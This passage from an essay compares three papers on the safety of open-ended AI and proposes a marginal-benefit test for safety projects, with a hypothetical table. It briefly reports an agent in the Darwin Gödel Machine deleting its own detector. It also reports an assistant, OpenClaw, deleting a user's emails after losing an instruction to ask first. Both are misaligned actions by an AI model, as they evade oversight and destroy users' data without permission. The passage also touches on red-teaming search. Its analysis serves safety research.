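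This approach assumes that lessons from small systems carry over to powerful ones, which the paper acknowledges is uncertain. The paper makes few firm recommendations and doesn't discuss using open-ended search to test other systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune helped develop, later supplied the kind of evidence the paper sought when one of the machine's agents deleted its own detector in a cheap, contained experiment.

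Hughes and colleagues think superhuman AI can't exist without open-endedness. They want researchers to pursue safety and open-endedness "in tandem", since the right safety method may depend on how the system works. They also argue that safety and usefulness largely coincide. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, it is no longer learnable, and so no longer open-ended, for them. They expect a system nobody can direct to produce obscure theorems or useless proteins.

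The argument's weak point is its assumption that an opaque system is useless to its owner. A company could profit for years from trading strategies or chip layouts that no employee understands, and would have little commercial reason to wait for an explanation. Hughes and colleagues mention Rainbow Teaming, but they don't present it as a safety benefit. They come closest to describing such a benefit when they express a wish for open-ended systems whose safety improves as new risks appear.

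Sheth and colleagues put safety first, but their paper is ambiguous about whether it must come before development or only before deployment. They refer to deployment in the title and "further development" in their position statement, then say in a later reply to critics that they don't want development "broadly constrained". The reading most consistent with the rest of the paper is that research may continue while its risks get dedicated study, but high-stakes uses should wait for oversight. They also want policymakers to require audits of sufficiently capable systems.

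Their main technical argument is that a safety certificate for an open-ended system holds only for a limited time. Let R_t(A) be the harm that an observer at time t expects from an artifact A, and let ε be the most harm considered acceptable. The observer may find the next artifact acceptable, R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε, while a later one from the same system exceeds the limit, R_t(A_t*) > ε. In a reported incident they cite, an assistant called OpenClaw lost an earlier instruction to ask first when its working memory filled up, and it began deleting a user's emails. OpenClaw is only partly open-ended, so using it as evidence assumes that partly open-ended systems show the same risks in a milder form.

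Of the three papers, this one discusses safety uses the most. It lists red teaming of ordinary models and automated interpretability research as opportunities for open-ended AI. In response to the claim that such methods make systems more robust, it says their risks still need analysis despite this benefit. But its main example of red teaming is Rainbow Teaming. Under the definition the paper adopts, Rainbow Teaming's grid stops being open-ended once it fills, so delaying open-ended agents would not affect that safety use.

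### A test of marginal benefit

None of the three positions says how to judge a particular project. The tests that biologists apply to gain-of-function research suggest a simple comparison, in which a project counts only for what it adds:

net benefit = (K − K₀) − (H − H₀)

K is the harm that people can prevent with the safety knowledge the project produces, and K₀ is the harm they could prevent with the best existing method. H is the expected harm if the project goes ahead, and H₀ is the expected harm from what others would build anyway. Since other groups usually develop the same dangerous method eventually, H − H₀ is roughly the number of months sooner the method arrives because of the project, multiplied by the expected harm per month.

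The table works through two hypothetical projects. One runs a Rainbow Teaming search on a new chatbot and publishes a better judge. The other builds an agent that rewrites itself to invent new safety tests, and publishes how the agent works. The numbers are illustrative and show expected harm in millions of dollars, except in rows labeled as months.

| | Established search | Frontier open-ended system |
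|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented with the project (K) | 50 | 80 |
| Harm prevented with the best existing method (K₀) | 40 | 50 |
| Added safety knowledge (K − K₀) | 10 | 30 |
| Months by which others get the method sooner | 0.5 | 6 |
| Expected harm per month | 2 | 10 |
| Added hazard (H − H₀) | 1 | 60 |
| Net benefit | +9 | −30 |

The frontier project adds three times as much safety knowledge but still does not break even. It would if it brought the method forward by only three months, so the decision depends on how far ahead of others the team is. Keeping the method private could also change the answer, though a private method prevents less harm elsewhere.

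The case for the frontier project gets stronger as the target chatbots improve. Suppose they improve until the established search prevents only 20 instead of 50, which the scaling results suggest could happen if the attacker isn't updated. The frontier project then adds 60 and breaks even at six months. The test is therefore worth repeating as models improve.

K₀ is easy to set too low. In the *Claudini* experiments, the agents' best method had an error of 0.26 on new targets, compared with 4.02 for the strongest published method at its default settings. After automatic tuning, the published methods reached 2.45, which reduced the agents' improvement from about fifteenfold to about ninefold. A team that proposes a frontier system for safety should first compare it with a properly tuned established method, using a current model as attacker. OpenAI made the fair comparison for GPT-Red by testing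 it against GPT-5.5 with the same tools.

H₀ is easy to set too high, because every developer can say that someone else would build the system anyway. If ten companies reason this way, each counts its own added hazard as nearly zero, even though together they produce all of the hazard. The months of advance are a fair measure for a small team that can't influence the others, but companies that could agree on a common pace should count the hazard of the whole group.
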